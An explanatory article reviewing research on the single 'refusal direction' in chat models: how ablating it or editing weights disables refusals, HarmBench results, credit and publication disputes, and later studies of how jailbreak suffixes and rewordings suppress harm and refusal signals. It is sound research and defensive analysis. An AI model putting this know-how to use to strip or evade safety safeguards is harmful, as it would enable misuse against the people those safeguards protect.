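The length of this vector *r*, written |*r*|, is the distance between the two averages. Dividing *r* by its length gives r̂, which points the same way but has length 1. The component of any activation *x* along this direction is the number r̂ᵀ*x*, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

Directional ablation replaces each activation with

*x*′ = *x* − r̂r̂ᵀ*x*.

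The term r̂ᵀ*x* is the component just defined. Multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector, and subtracting that vector from *x* leaves a new activation whose component along r̂ is exactly zero.

Activation addition replaces the activation with

*x*′ = *x* + *r*.

This raises the component along r̂ by |*r*|, the gap between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one, so the researchers don't have to choose the size of the increase.

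The team ablated the direction throughout the model but added it at only one layer. A reader of the April post asked why. The post doesn't discuss the choice, but the structure of the residual stream suggests a reason. An added signal carries forward to later layers by default, but any later layer may write a removed signal back in, and the test of necessity only works if the signal stays out.

### An example in two dimensions

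Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (4, 7) and (6, 5), with an average of (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). Then *r* = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

In this example, a new harmful prompt has the activation (7, 6), and its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9. A new harmless prompt has the activation (2, 1) and a component of 2. Ablation and addition change these activations as follows.

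| Activation | Value | Component along r̂ | Component at right angles to r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | (7, 6) | 9 | 2 |
| Harmful prompt after ablation | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless prompt | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless prompt after addition | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless prompt after ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

Neither operation changes the last column. That column stands for the thousands of other dimensions in a real model, which hold the request's topic, its language and everything else needed for a sensible answer. Addition raises the harmless prompt's value from 2 to 7, close to the average of 7.8 for harmful prompts.

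The bottom row shows that ablation also changes harmless prompts. It sets their value to zero, whereas their average here is normally 2.8. This change is smaller than for the harmful prompt, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that the model will still work normally, so side effects need a separate test.

### Thirteen models and a few hundred prompts

The SPAR experiments had used one model and 16 harmful prompts, all asking how to make a dangerous object. For the paper, the team used 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

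| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Main method of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning on example replies |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning on example replies |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 | Optimization on preferences between replies |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Optimization on preferences between replies |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 | Optimization on preferences between replies |

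The team found a single refusal direction in models trained with each of the two kinds of safety training in the last column, so the result is not specific to one method.

For each model, the researchers computed the averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. The harmful prompts came from public collections used to test safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Each layer and each position after the request gave a different vector, so there were many candidates per model. The researchers tried them all on a validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and kept one.

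The best of many candidates may do well on 64 prompts by luck, so the team ran the final tests on prompts it had not used to compute or select the direction. The 100 harmful test requests came from JailbreakBench and covered ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment, disinformation, privacy and physical harm. The 100 harmless requests came from Alpaca.

The main advance over the SPAR evidence is the use of ten categories. The researchers used the same vector for every request, so a model with one direction for dangerous objects and another for fraud would have failed this test, or at least shown an obvious gap between categories.

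The interventions also help to address a weakness in the training sets. Benchmark requests also differ from everyday instructions in tone and vocabulary, so the vector could in principle mostly represent "sounds like a benchmark prompt". But there is no obvious reason why adding such a vector to an ordinary request would make the model refuse.

### Two scores

The team scored each reply in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains at least one phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. This score is 1 if the model classifies the reply as safe and 0 otherwise.

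Either score alone can be badly wrong.

| Reply to a harmful request | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Declines with a stock phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Declines in unusual words | 0 | 1 |
| Produces nonsense | 0 | 1 |
| Apologizes, then gives the harmful answer | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

An intervention that broke the model completely would reduce the refusal score to zero, which would look like a perfect success if that were the only measure. The safety score would stay high because nonsense is harmless, so both scores fall only when the model actually complies. The classifier used for the safety score makes mistakes, and it doesn't measure whether an unsafe reply is accurate or useful.

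### What happened when the team removed the direction

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful test requests, and the classifier judged nearly all of their replies safe. Ablating the direction sharply lowered both refusal and safety scores across the 13 models. The models mostly complied with the requests, so the low refusal scores weren't just a result of broken text.

The method did not eliminate all refusals. One reader of the April post put the remaining share at 2% to 7% and asked whether those refusals had another dimension in common. Testing this would have been a useful follow-up, because they could be random failures of the method or evidence of a second mechanism.

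Readers who tried to repeat the work had mixed success. One reproduced it on several models but had a lot of trouble with Llama 3, where the effect appeared on some narrow prompts and not on others. The reader's setup may have been at fault, since the team's own results include both sizes of Llama 3, but the trouble suggests that the outcome depends on choosing the vector well. Panickssery, who had worked on the problem before, also wrote in the comments that it is easy to reduce refusal somewhat or to cause a lot of extra refusal, but hard to remove refusal fully unless the technique and the vector are right.

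### What happened when the team added it

When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally gives a list. After the team added the refusal direction, it refused. Across the five families, the models also refused most of the other harmless test requests, although they had answered nearly all of them before. The team used only the refusal score for these requests, since a reply about yoga is safe whether the model answers or refuses.

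The researchers called this result "unsurprising" in April. They noted that Zou and colleagues had already raised Vicuna 13B's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points when they added a harmfulness direction. The new effect was much larger. Removing refusal was harder, and the team knew of no earlier work that had reliably done it with a direction.

One reader noticed that the model regularly gave ethical reasons for the induced refusals, and wondered whether the vector represented how unethical a request is or just a threshold for refusing, with the model making up a reason afterwards. The replies about pies and teddy bears in the SPAR experiments raised the same question. A model that has learned to refuse mostly on ethical grounds would probably give ethical reasons whatever caused the refusal, so the wording of the refusals can't show which interpretation is right.

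### A weaker kind of evidence

The April post also includes a visual argument. The team applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. The first direction alone separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it was identical to the difference in means. The team called this "strong evidence" that refusal occupies one dimension.

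The analysis shows that harmful and harmless prompts are far apart in these layers, but only the interventions connect that separation to refusal. A mixture of two well-separated groups of points usually varies most along the line between them, so the analysis would give the same picture for any two sets of prompts that the model represents very differently, such as French and German prompts.

### The system prompt

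The team also found that editing a model's weights can make the effect of ablation permanent. It tested the edited models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier judges whether each reply carries out the request, which is a stricter test than checking that the reply contains no apology.

HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. The team ran the benchmark with and without that prompt. The table shows the share of requests that each altered model carried out.

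| Altered model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The small difference for Qwen 7B is seven requests out of 159, which may be due to chance. For Llama 2 7B, the two counts are 36 and 127.

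Qwen's default prompt does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant, while Llama 2's is a long paragraph of instructions to avoid harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. A model that has lost its refusal direction can still follow instructions, including instructions to avoid harmful content, which is probably why the Llama 2 models kept refusing.

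If so, the result counts against a strict reading of the paper's title. The alteration keeps the model from writing along the refusal direction, with or without a system prompt. Llama 2 70B still carried out fewer than 5% of the requests, so something other than that direction must have stopped it. Zheng and colleagues (2024), whose work the team discussed in April, had reported a compatible result. In the models they studied, safety system prompts shifted activations along a different direction from the one that separates harmful from harmless requests, and this shift influenced refusal more directly.

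HarmBench counts evasive or watered-down answers as failures, so Llama 2 may not have refused every request it failed to carry out. The figures also don't make the security problem much smaller, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt. The right-hand column is therefore more relevant to misuse, while the left-hand column is more informative about how refusal works.

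### Whether the models still worked

As part of the more thorough evaluation that readers had asked for in April, the team tested the models before and after alteration on the standard benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science questions), and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Scores on all three changed only slightly, some rising and some falling.

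GSM8K is probably the most reassuring of these, because solving a word problem usually requires a model to write out several steps that follow from one another. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by ranking four letters, even if its longer replies have become incoherent.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, was the exception. Scores fell consistently after the alteration, by about 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

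Arditi and colleagues proposed that many TruthfulQA questions come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The benchmark has categories for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, and a cautious model may avoid a falsehood by declining to endorse it. Researchers who removed safety training by further fine-tuning had also seen TruthfulQA scores drop, which suggests that the drop comes with the loss of refusal and isn't specific to this method.

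The explanation is plausible, but the drop could have another cause. The direction might carry some information about whether a claim is dubious, in which case removing it would make the model slightly more likely to accept dubious claims on any topic. Comparing the drop on questions about conspiracies with the drop on questions about geography, for example, would help distinguish the two explanations.

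These benchmarks also can't detect every change, because they measure knowledge and reasoning. A model could become somewhat worse at judging tone or a user's intentions and still get the same score on GSM8K.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

The paper describes the refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Its experiments support a weaker claim than those terms imply in logic, where a single counterexample would refute either one.

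The direction was necessary in the sense that refusals mostly stopped when the team removed it. Unlike removing the six attention heads in SPAR, ablating the direction left no strong backup mechanism for refusal, at least on the JailbreakBench requests without a system prompt. The exceptions were the few surviving refusals and the behaviour of Llama 2 under its default prompt.

The direction was sufficient in the sense that when the team added it, the model mostly refused, even though nothing in the request called for a refusal. The rest of the model was still needed to turn that signal into a sentence.

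Together, the two results still don't show that r̂ is the only refusal direction. Suppose the two-dimensional model above also refused some requests through the direction (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along r̂. Ablating r̂ turns this second direction into (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8. It has lost a fifth of its strength, and if refusal needs a strong enough signal, that loss might be enough to stop it. A successful ablation is therefore compatible with several overlapping refusal directions. It does rule out a backup direction at right angles to r̂ that is strong enough to cause refusal alone, because ablation would have left it unchanged.

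This kind of overlap became relevant later, when *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reported geometrically distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

The 2024 evidence also covers only refusals of harmful requests, and the requests tested were mostly short, direct and obviously objectionable. Models also decline when they lack an ability, such as looking up today's weather, or when a request is too vague to answer. The team tested neither of these cases, so its evidence doesn't extend to refusal in general.

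### What the team left open

The name "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does, and the team left open what it represents. One reader suggested investigating this by discussing harm and danger with a model whose refusal direction had been removed. If the model could no longer tell a dangerous act from a safe one, the direction would probably represent the concept of harm. If it could still explain why an act is dangerous but helped with it anyway, the direction would seem more like a decision to refuse.

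Another reader asked whether base models have the direction before any safety training. In April, the team gave the preliminary answer that base models seemed to learn "some harmful feature" which safety fine-tuning then connects to refusal. In the paper, the team reported that the chat models' refusal directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding base models. This fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses a distinction the model already makes. But the evidence is correlational, and a direction can separate two groups of prompts in a base model without affecting the model's behavior.

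Arditi and colleagues also did not explain how a model computes the direction from a request. They suggested tracing circuits of sparse features, the kind that sparse autoencoders extract. They compared the refusal direction to what researchers at Anthropic had called "high-level action features", which trigger a behaviour lasting many tokens. If the comparison holds, a single signal near the start would produce a refusal of several sentences. The paper's experiments don't test this directly.

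The extraction method was simple, and the researchers regarded the paper as showing that such a direction exists, not as finding the best way to locate it. LEACE is an earlier method that erases a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. One of the researchers behind it suggested in the comments that LEACE should work at least as well as ablation. A cleaner direction might reduce the number of remaining refusals or the loss on TruthfulQA. If it changed neither, the extraction method would be less likely to be the cause.

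The team made no claim about larger models, proprietary models or models trained in other ways. It couldn't test proprietary models because the experiments require access to activations. The result held across the sizes the team tested, which is some reason to expect it to hold in slightly larger models, but the researchers said they weren't certain it would.

### From the April post to the NeurIPS paper

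The main claim stayed the same across the versions, but the tests behind it changed. In April the team induced refusal by setting each harmless prompt's component along r̂ to the average for harmful prompts. In the two-dimensional example, this would put every harmless prompt at 7.8. For the paper, the team instead added *r*, which moves a prompt from 2 to 7 and another from 3 to 8 and so keeps the difference between them. The team also reduced the number of harmless test requests from 128 to 100.

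The team also changed how it chose among the candidate vectors. In April it considered only how well each one removed refusal, and the chosen vector turned out to induce refusal as well, though nobody had selected it for that. For the paper, the researchers also required a candidate to induce refusal on the validation prompts and to leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts largely unchanged. This is a sensible way to find a good vector, but it makes the later success at inducing refusal, even on new prompts, slightly weaker evidence than the April result.

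The paper added evaluations on HarmBench and the capability benchmarks, and an analysis of how adversarial suffixes suppress the direction. The group presented a version that summer at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. In the abstract, Arditi and colleagues described a method that "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities".

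The NeurIPS abstract adds the claim that the weight edit is simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. Readers had argued about that comparison in April, when one commenter challenged another to produce evidence either way. The abstract's wording about refusal is also slightly stronger, as it now describes the method as disabling "a model's ability to refuse". That is a reasonable summary for the Qwen models, but Llama 2 70B, given its default system prompt, still failed to carry out 152 of the 159 requests.

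## April 2024 onwards: disputes over credit and over publishing

Arditi's team posted its result on 27 April 2024, and within about a day two researchers complained that it repeated their own work. Other readers doubted that the result was useful. The team also had to explain why it published a new way to undo safety training, a decision that Nanda later reassessed.

### Who had shown what

Andy Zou, first author of the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, and his coauthor Dan Hendrycks made the complaint. Hendrycks posted Zou's comments along with his own. Zou wrote that section 6.2 of their paper "shows exactly this", and that an online demonstration published with the paper had already got a chat model to comply by adding a "harmlessness" direction. Zou was a MATS mentor that winter, and Hendrycks said that he and Zou had each discussed the 2023 paper with a member of the refusal team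 months before the post.

Both groups had compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They differed mainly in what they did with the resulting direction.

| | Zou and colleagues | Arditi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Vicuna 13B in section 6.2; Llama 2 in the demonstration | 13 models from five families |
| Adding the direction to harmless prompts | Refusal rate rose by 8 percentage points | Models refused most requests |
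| Defending against jailbreak suffixes | Amplified the harmfulness signal where it was weak, which increased refusals | Proposed no defence |
| Removing refusal | Subtraction, shown online for one prompt | Ablation, tested on 100 requests per model |

Zou argued that the differences were minor. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, the direction affects refusal, and "merely adding a negative sign" makes the model refuse less often. Ablation is a kind of subtraction in which the amount subtracted depends on the activation. Hendrycks said that their group had also tried ablation and hadn't found enough benefit to justify the extra complication. On this view, the refusal team had repeated a known experiment on more models.

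Arditi replied that the team claimed no novelty for inducing refusal. Its main result was a way to remove refusal consistently while keeping the model's text coherent, which section 6.2 doesn't attempt. The team hadn't known about the demonstration. Arditi also explained why ablation might work where changing the sign fails. On most harmless prompts, the component along the refusal direction is close to zero, so ablation puts a harmful prompt roughly where a harmless one would be. He said this observation led the team to try ablation.

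The evidence from 2023 favours Arditi on this point. Subtracting Panickssery's refusal vector had no measurable effect on Llama 2's free-text replies, so changing the sign was evidently not enough in that case. An 8-point rise in refusals is also little evidence that refusal *depends* on a direction. But Zou and colleagues published the weaker claim first, and the post should have credited them for it.

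Panickssery also had a claim to priority, since as far as she could tell, her August 2023 post was the earliest work to change a chat model's refusals by shifting its activations in this way. She still considered the new result novel compared with both her work and Zou's, because the team had removed refusal fully with much less damage to the text, tested many models and studied ablation thoroughly instead of just mentioning it as an option. She wasn't neutral, because she had mentored the project in SPAR and later became a coauthor.

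Hendrycks replied that the 2023 paper also covered several models, intervened at several layers and edited weights. Panickssery looked again and found no weight editing of the same kind, only a method that retrains the model. She asked whether his group had investigated these choices specifically for removing refusal, which she knew from experience to be difficult.

The accusation of misconduct was more serious. Zou wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, although he allowed that norms for blog posts are weaker. Arditi had said that the team examined section 6.2 carefully before writing, which made the omission look deliberate. He later clarified that the team had read it to check that its own findings were distinct. He apologized for the missing citation, and on 28 April the team added a related-work section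 that acknowledged significant overlap on inducing refusal.

Arditi also pointed out that the request for a citation was added to the original complaint only after he had replied, so his reply addressed the charge of duplicate work and not the request. A researcher who knew the whole team but had no part in the project thought both sides were assuming bad faith. He thought the team had assigned credit poorly at first, but that the plagiarism charge was wrong. After Nanda publicly agreed that the earlier paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it, Hendrycks said a fair citation would settle the matter.

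### Posting a preview

The team had presented *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* as a preview of its paper, which followed about seven weeks later. Posting early gave the team a dated public claim to the result when other researchers were close to reaching it. The team held back its work on jailbreaks for the paper.

Readers also improved the paper by asking for better tests of coherence and finding mistakes that the team could still correct. One noticed that the new section on related work wrongly credited a 2022 paper with changing a model's activations.

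The team had to answer a charge of plagiarism in public, and the argument over credit took up much of the early discussion. Panickssery thought people should be free to share updates without a complete literature review, especially when so many similar papers and posts had come out around the same time. Hendrycks replied that he would agree if they didn't expect anyone to cite those updates, but the refusal team had included instructions for citing its work, so he expected it to cite others properly. Otherwise, he argued, researchers would have an incentive to post daily notes to claim ideas, which would put everyone under more pressure.

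These positions are easier to reconcile than they appear in the exchange. A paragraph on the closest earlier work, rather than a complete review, would probably have been enough to avoid the dispute. The team wrote considerably more than that within a day of the complaint.

### Whether the result was useful

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside trained networks, was already under pressure to show results. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue that included Nanda, one participant argued that the field wasn't yet useful and explained little of what models do. Nanda offered the refusal result as a partial answer to this criticism. He said tentatively that the team had succeeded in applying its methods to a real task, though less than he would have liked.

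One commenter pointed out that fine-tuning could already remove refusals, and doubted that someone who tried every method and kept the best would choose the team's. The commenter argued that a practical task is valuable mainly because it lets researchers compare a technique with well-tuned alternatives, which the team had not yet done. Without that comparison, the commenter said, the result did not make it less likely that the team's techniques were "fake".

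Another commenter replied that the choice of task matters even if fine-tuning works better. Researchers who search a model for anything they can interpret will find something, such as a feature for Arabic text, but they may learn only that their methods work where the search is easy. The refusal team had instead picked one of the fairly few problems that many people considered important, and had got an interesting result. The sceptic conceded that this made the result "slightly better". Nanda agreed with the defence, and added that a cheaper way to remove a model's safeguards was a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful". He wanted more tests before confidently claiming that the method was cheaper.

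A third commenter supported the choice of a hard, widely studied problem because interpretability researchers so easily fool themselves. The commenter had worked on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, and now thought the explanation from late 2022 was incomplete in important ways. Researchers can guard against such mistakes by collecting compelling evidence at every level of detail, which is very hard, or by doing something difficult that existing methods can't. Even so, the commenter didn't think the refusal result was any better grounded than similar work on directions.

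The sceptic was right that a method has to be compared with the alternatives before anyone can call it useful. But the team's account of refusal can be correct even if fine-tuning is the better tool. It implied that removing one direction would stop refusals and leave the rest of the model working, a prediction that could easily have failed and that doesn't depend on how well fine-tuning works.

One commenter suggested testing the method against other jailbreaks on HarmBench, and another replied that beating the best of them under the same assumptions would be impressive. Arditi and colleagues included such a comparison in the paper. Their method did well against other general jailbreaks, and on the Qwen models it roughly matched attacks tailored to each request. This only partly answers the objection, because those attacks work by changing the prompt. Anyone who can edit a model's weights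 can also fine-tune it, so fine-tuning is the more relevant comparison.

Nanda later pointed to the method's popularity. He didn't know why people preferred it to fine-tuning, but he took their preference as evidence that it was better by *some* measure. That measure is most likely convenience, which makes the method useful to the people who chose it but doesn't show that the altered models are any better.

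Nanda's standard has since moved closer to the sceptic's. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he doubted that he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving scores for sparse autoencoders without knowing whether the technique helped with anything. He also described a case in which a simple difference between activations on two prompts had worked after more elaborate methods failed. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He doesn't think the refusal paper did much to change his mind, although it fits his later view.

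AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues against the field more broadly, on the grounds that complex systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms and that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. The refusal project partly supports this argument, since the team learned little from tracing attention heads and much more from a single quantity that summarizes the outputs of many heads. But that quantity is also internal to the model, and the team could not have found it by studying only the model's replies.

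One reader objected to the task itself, arguing that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, so refusals mostly enforce company policy. Nanda had no interest in stopping models from using rude words, but he thought refusals would matter once models could help terrorists make better biological weapons. Another reader gave the example of a model that browses the web and finds a page with instructions to send out private data. Such a model has to be able to refuse, and it is no longer obvious who the user is.

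### Whether to publish

A simple way to remove refusals could do harm if refusals help prevent misuse. The team raised this concern itself, but argued in the April post that publication introduced no new risk, because cheap fine-tuning already undid safety training and the base models were public. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledged that their method made removing refusals slightly easier. They judged that the risk of misuse from current models was probably low but could soon become significant as models improved. They also hoped that showing how fragile safety training is would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage stronger methods.

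The argument from base models is fairly weak, since a model without instruction tuning is a poor substitute for a chat model with only its refusals removed. The argument from fine-tuning is better. Nanda reasoned at the time that anyone who wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one. Only one person would need to do this, because everyone else could then download the result.

He later wrote that he had been wrong about the demand. By his count, about 5,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have names indicating that they were made with an adaptation of the technique, and three of them have more than 100,000 downloads each. He thinks it caught on because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, which matters most to people with little computing power, and because others wrote good software and tutorials for it.

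Nanda still thinks the effect on misuse was small, because open models without refusals would have been available without the paper. He had hoped the paper would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He says it probably did, but he doesn't know whether anyone acted differently as a result. He believes the paper's influence on research outweighs these effects, including the harmful ones. As its supervisor, he has an interest in that conclusion, though he admits the mistake about demand.

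The number of altered models is only weak evidence of harm. Many of them are probably versions of the same few popular models, and some users may just be tired of over-refusal. Many people wanted such models, but the count doesn't measure how many would have gone without one if the team had not published. But a cheap method lets people alter more models, and probably sooner after each release, than they would if they had to fine-tune each one. Nanda leaves this out when he argues that one determined person is enough.

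The team could also have published the finding without its working demonstration. That might have delayed adoption, but probably not for long, because the method is simple and other people wrote much of the software that made it popular.

In April 2024 Nanda didn't think models could yet help terrorists make better biological weapons, but he expected that they eventually would. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four months. That is an overall estimate, and the gap may differ for particular dangerous skills. If it is roughly right for those skills too, people will be able to download an open model with a comparable skill within months of its appearance in a closed model, and then remove the refusals meant to prevent its misuse.

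By 2026, the team could no longer have justified publishing on the grounds that the risk was low. The case for publishing now depends almost entirely on the fact that fine-tuning can also remove refusals. As long as it can, keeping the method secret would have protected open models only from people who would neither fine-tune a model nor download a copy that someone else had altered.

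## 2024 to 2026: using the refusal direction to explain jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks change only the prompt, so the model's safety training is still in place when they succeed. The refusal direction helped researchers find out why that training has no effect. They could measure activity along the direction with and without a jailbreak, and check whether the refusal signal was missing or was present but didn't lead to a refusal.

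### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in their 2024 paper. They studied an adversarial suffix, a mostly unreadable string added to the end of a harmful request. Aaquib Syed had found one that worked across many requests on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models.

The team took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings served as a control, since any extra text might weaken the refusal signal. The team then computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token. This similarity is the activation's component along the direction divided by the activation's length. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

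The similarity was high for the requests alone and stayed high with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to roughly the level measured for 128 harmless requests.

To find where the signal was lost, the team calculated how much each attention head added along the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that added the most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended mainly to the suffix and added much less along the direction. Random strings had a much smaller effect.

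This mechanism is plausible, because a head that doesn't attend to the request can't carry information about it to the last token. But the team only observed the shift in attention. A stronger test would have been to make the heads attend to the request again and check whether refusals returned. The team acknowledged that it had studied only one model and one suffix.

### Registering harm and refusing

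The result seems to conflict with the 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that suffixes barely changed the harmfulness signal in Vicuna 13B. Arditi and colleagues noted the contrast but didn't explain it. The two groups may have measured different things.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last marker token after it. The model has read the whole request by both positions, but earlier work on the refusal direction had concentrated on the markers. An early clue was that the models refused harmful requests 15 to 37 percentage points less often without these markers.

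To tell a signal for harm from a signal for refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked at the models' mistakes. Llama 3, for example, refused to suggest the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". For each activation *h*, they computed

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*) − cos(*h*, *ν*),

where *μ* is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and *ν* is the average for harmless requests that it answered. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the first group. The average scores for the two kinds of mistake reversed between the positions, although in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers.

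| Mistake | Score at the end of the request | Score at the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers a harmful request | Positive | Negative |
| Model refuses a harmless request | Negative | Positive |

Activations at the end of the request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and activations at the last marker mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction by difference in means at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

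To separate the two directions causally, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They instructed the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the usual connection between harm and refusal, because "Certainly" normally signals compliance but here means that the request is harmful.

For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction left it unchanged.

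The change from "No" to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, since a signal that only caused refusals would have made "No" more likely. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret, because they are consistent with it leaving the judgment unchanged but also with it making "No" more likely regardless of the judgment. Either way, the two directions do different things, and the one Arditi's team found seems closer to a decision to refuse than to a concept of harm.

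Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. We would expect this if the model represents several kinds of harm that lead to a similar refusal signal.

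### Complying with a request that registers as harmful

The same score can show whether the harm signal remains after a successful jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues used it as a classifier for a proposed safeguard, counting a prompt as harmful if its average score across layers was positive. The table shows how often the classifier counted successful jailbreak prompts as harmful for each model.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Jailbreak template | Persuasive rewording |
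|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Suffixes almost never removed the harm signal, so the findings from 2023 and 2024 can both be right. A suffix can suppress the refusal direction at the last marker while the harm signal remains at the end of the user's text. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't test either model from the earlier experiments.

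Their result also suggests that the shift in attention may not fully explain how suffixes work. The suffix comes at the end of the user's text. If the activations there still carry the harm signal, heads that attend to the suffix could in principle read it, so something else may stop them from turning it into a refusal.

Unlike suffixes, persuasive rewording often removed the harm signal as well as the refusal signal, so the model processed the request as if it were harmless. A stronger connection between harm and refusal might help against suffixes, but it wouldn't help with prompts that the model doesn't represent as harmful.

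A model "registers" harm when its activations resemble those for other harmful requests and this signal can affect its answers to questions about harm. The term doesn't imply that the model knowingly does something wrong. The harm signal is also missing from some mistakes. Among harmful requests that the models answered without a jailbreak, the score was positive for 94% in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and all three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

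### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

Nina Panickssery also worked on a broader comparison of jailbreaks. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) pointed out that the 2023 finding came from one model and two types of jailbreak. They assembled 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and studied seven models. Their main analysis covered the more effective types on four models that were fairly easy to jailbreak.

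For each type, they averaged the change in activations between a plain request and its jailbreak version. The resulting "jailbreak vectors" were fairly similar to one another, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. Even the vector for unreadable suffixes resembled those for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Two control vectors were much less similar to the rest. One was for translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, and the other was for happiness.

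The vectors could still be similar for an incidental reason, such as the greater length of most jailbreak prompts. The researchers therefore tested whether subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak would stop jailbreaks of that type and others. They used only prompts that had succeeded, so the success rate began at 100%. They also tried subtracting random vectors, and jailbreak vectors without their component along a harmfulness direction.

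| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness component subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

Random vectors stopped at least about a third of the jailbreaks, probably because noise disrupts the model, so the second column is the right baseline. The jailbreak vectors worked very well compared with that baseline. Qwen's result should be treated with some caution, because subtracting the vectors also lowered its MMLU score by as much as 16 percentage points, while the Vicuna and MPT models lost less than 3 points.

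The last column suggests that many jailbreaks share a weakened harmfulness signal. Removing that component made the vectors much less effective in the Vicuna and Qwen models. It made little difference in MPT, so jailbreaks of that model must share something else. How much a type of jailbreak weakened the signal also did not predict how often it worked. Ball and colleagues concluded that weakening the harmfulness signal is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one.

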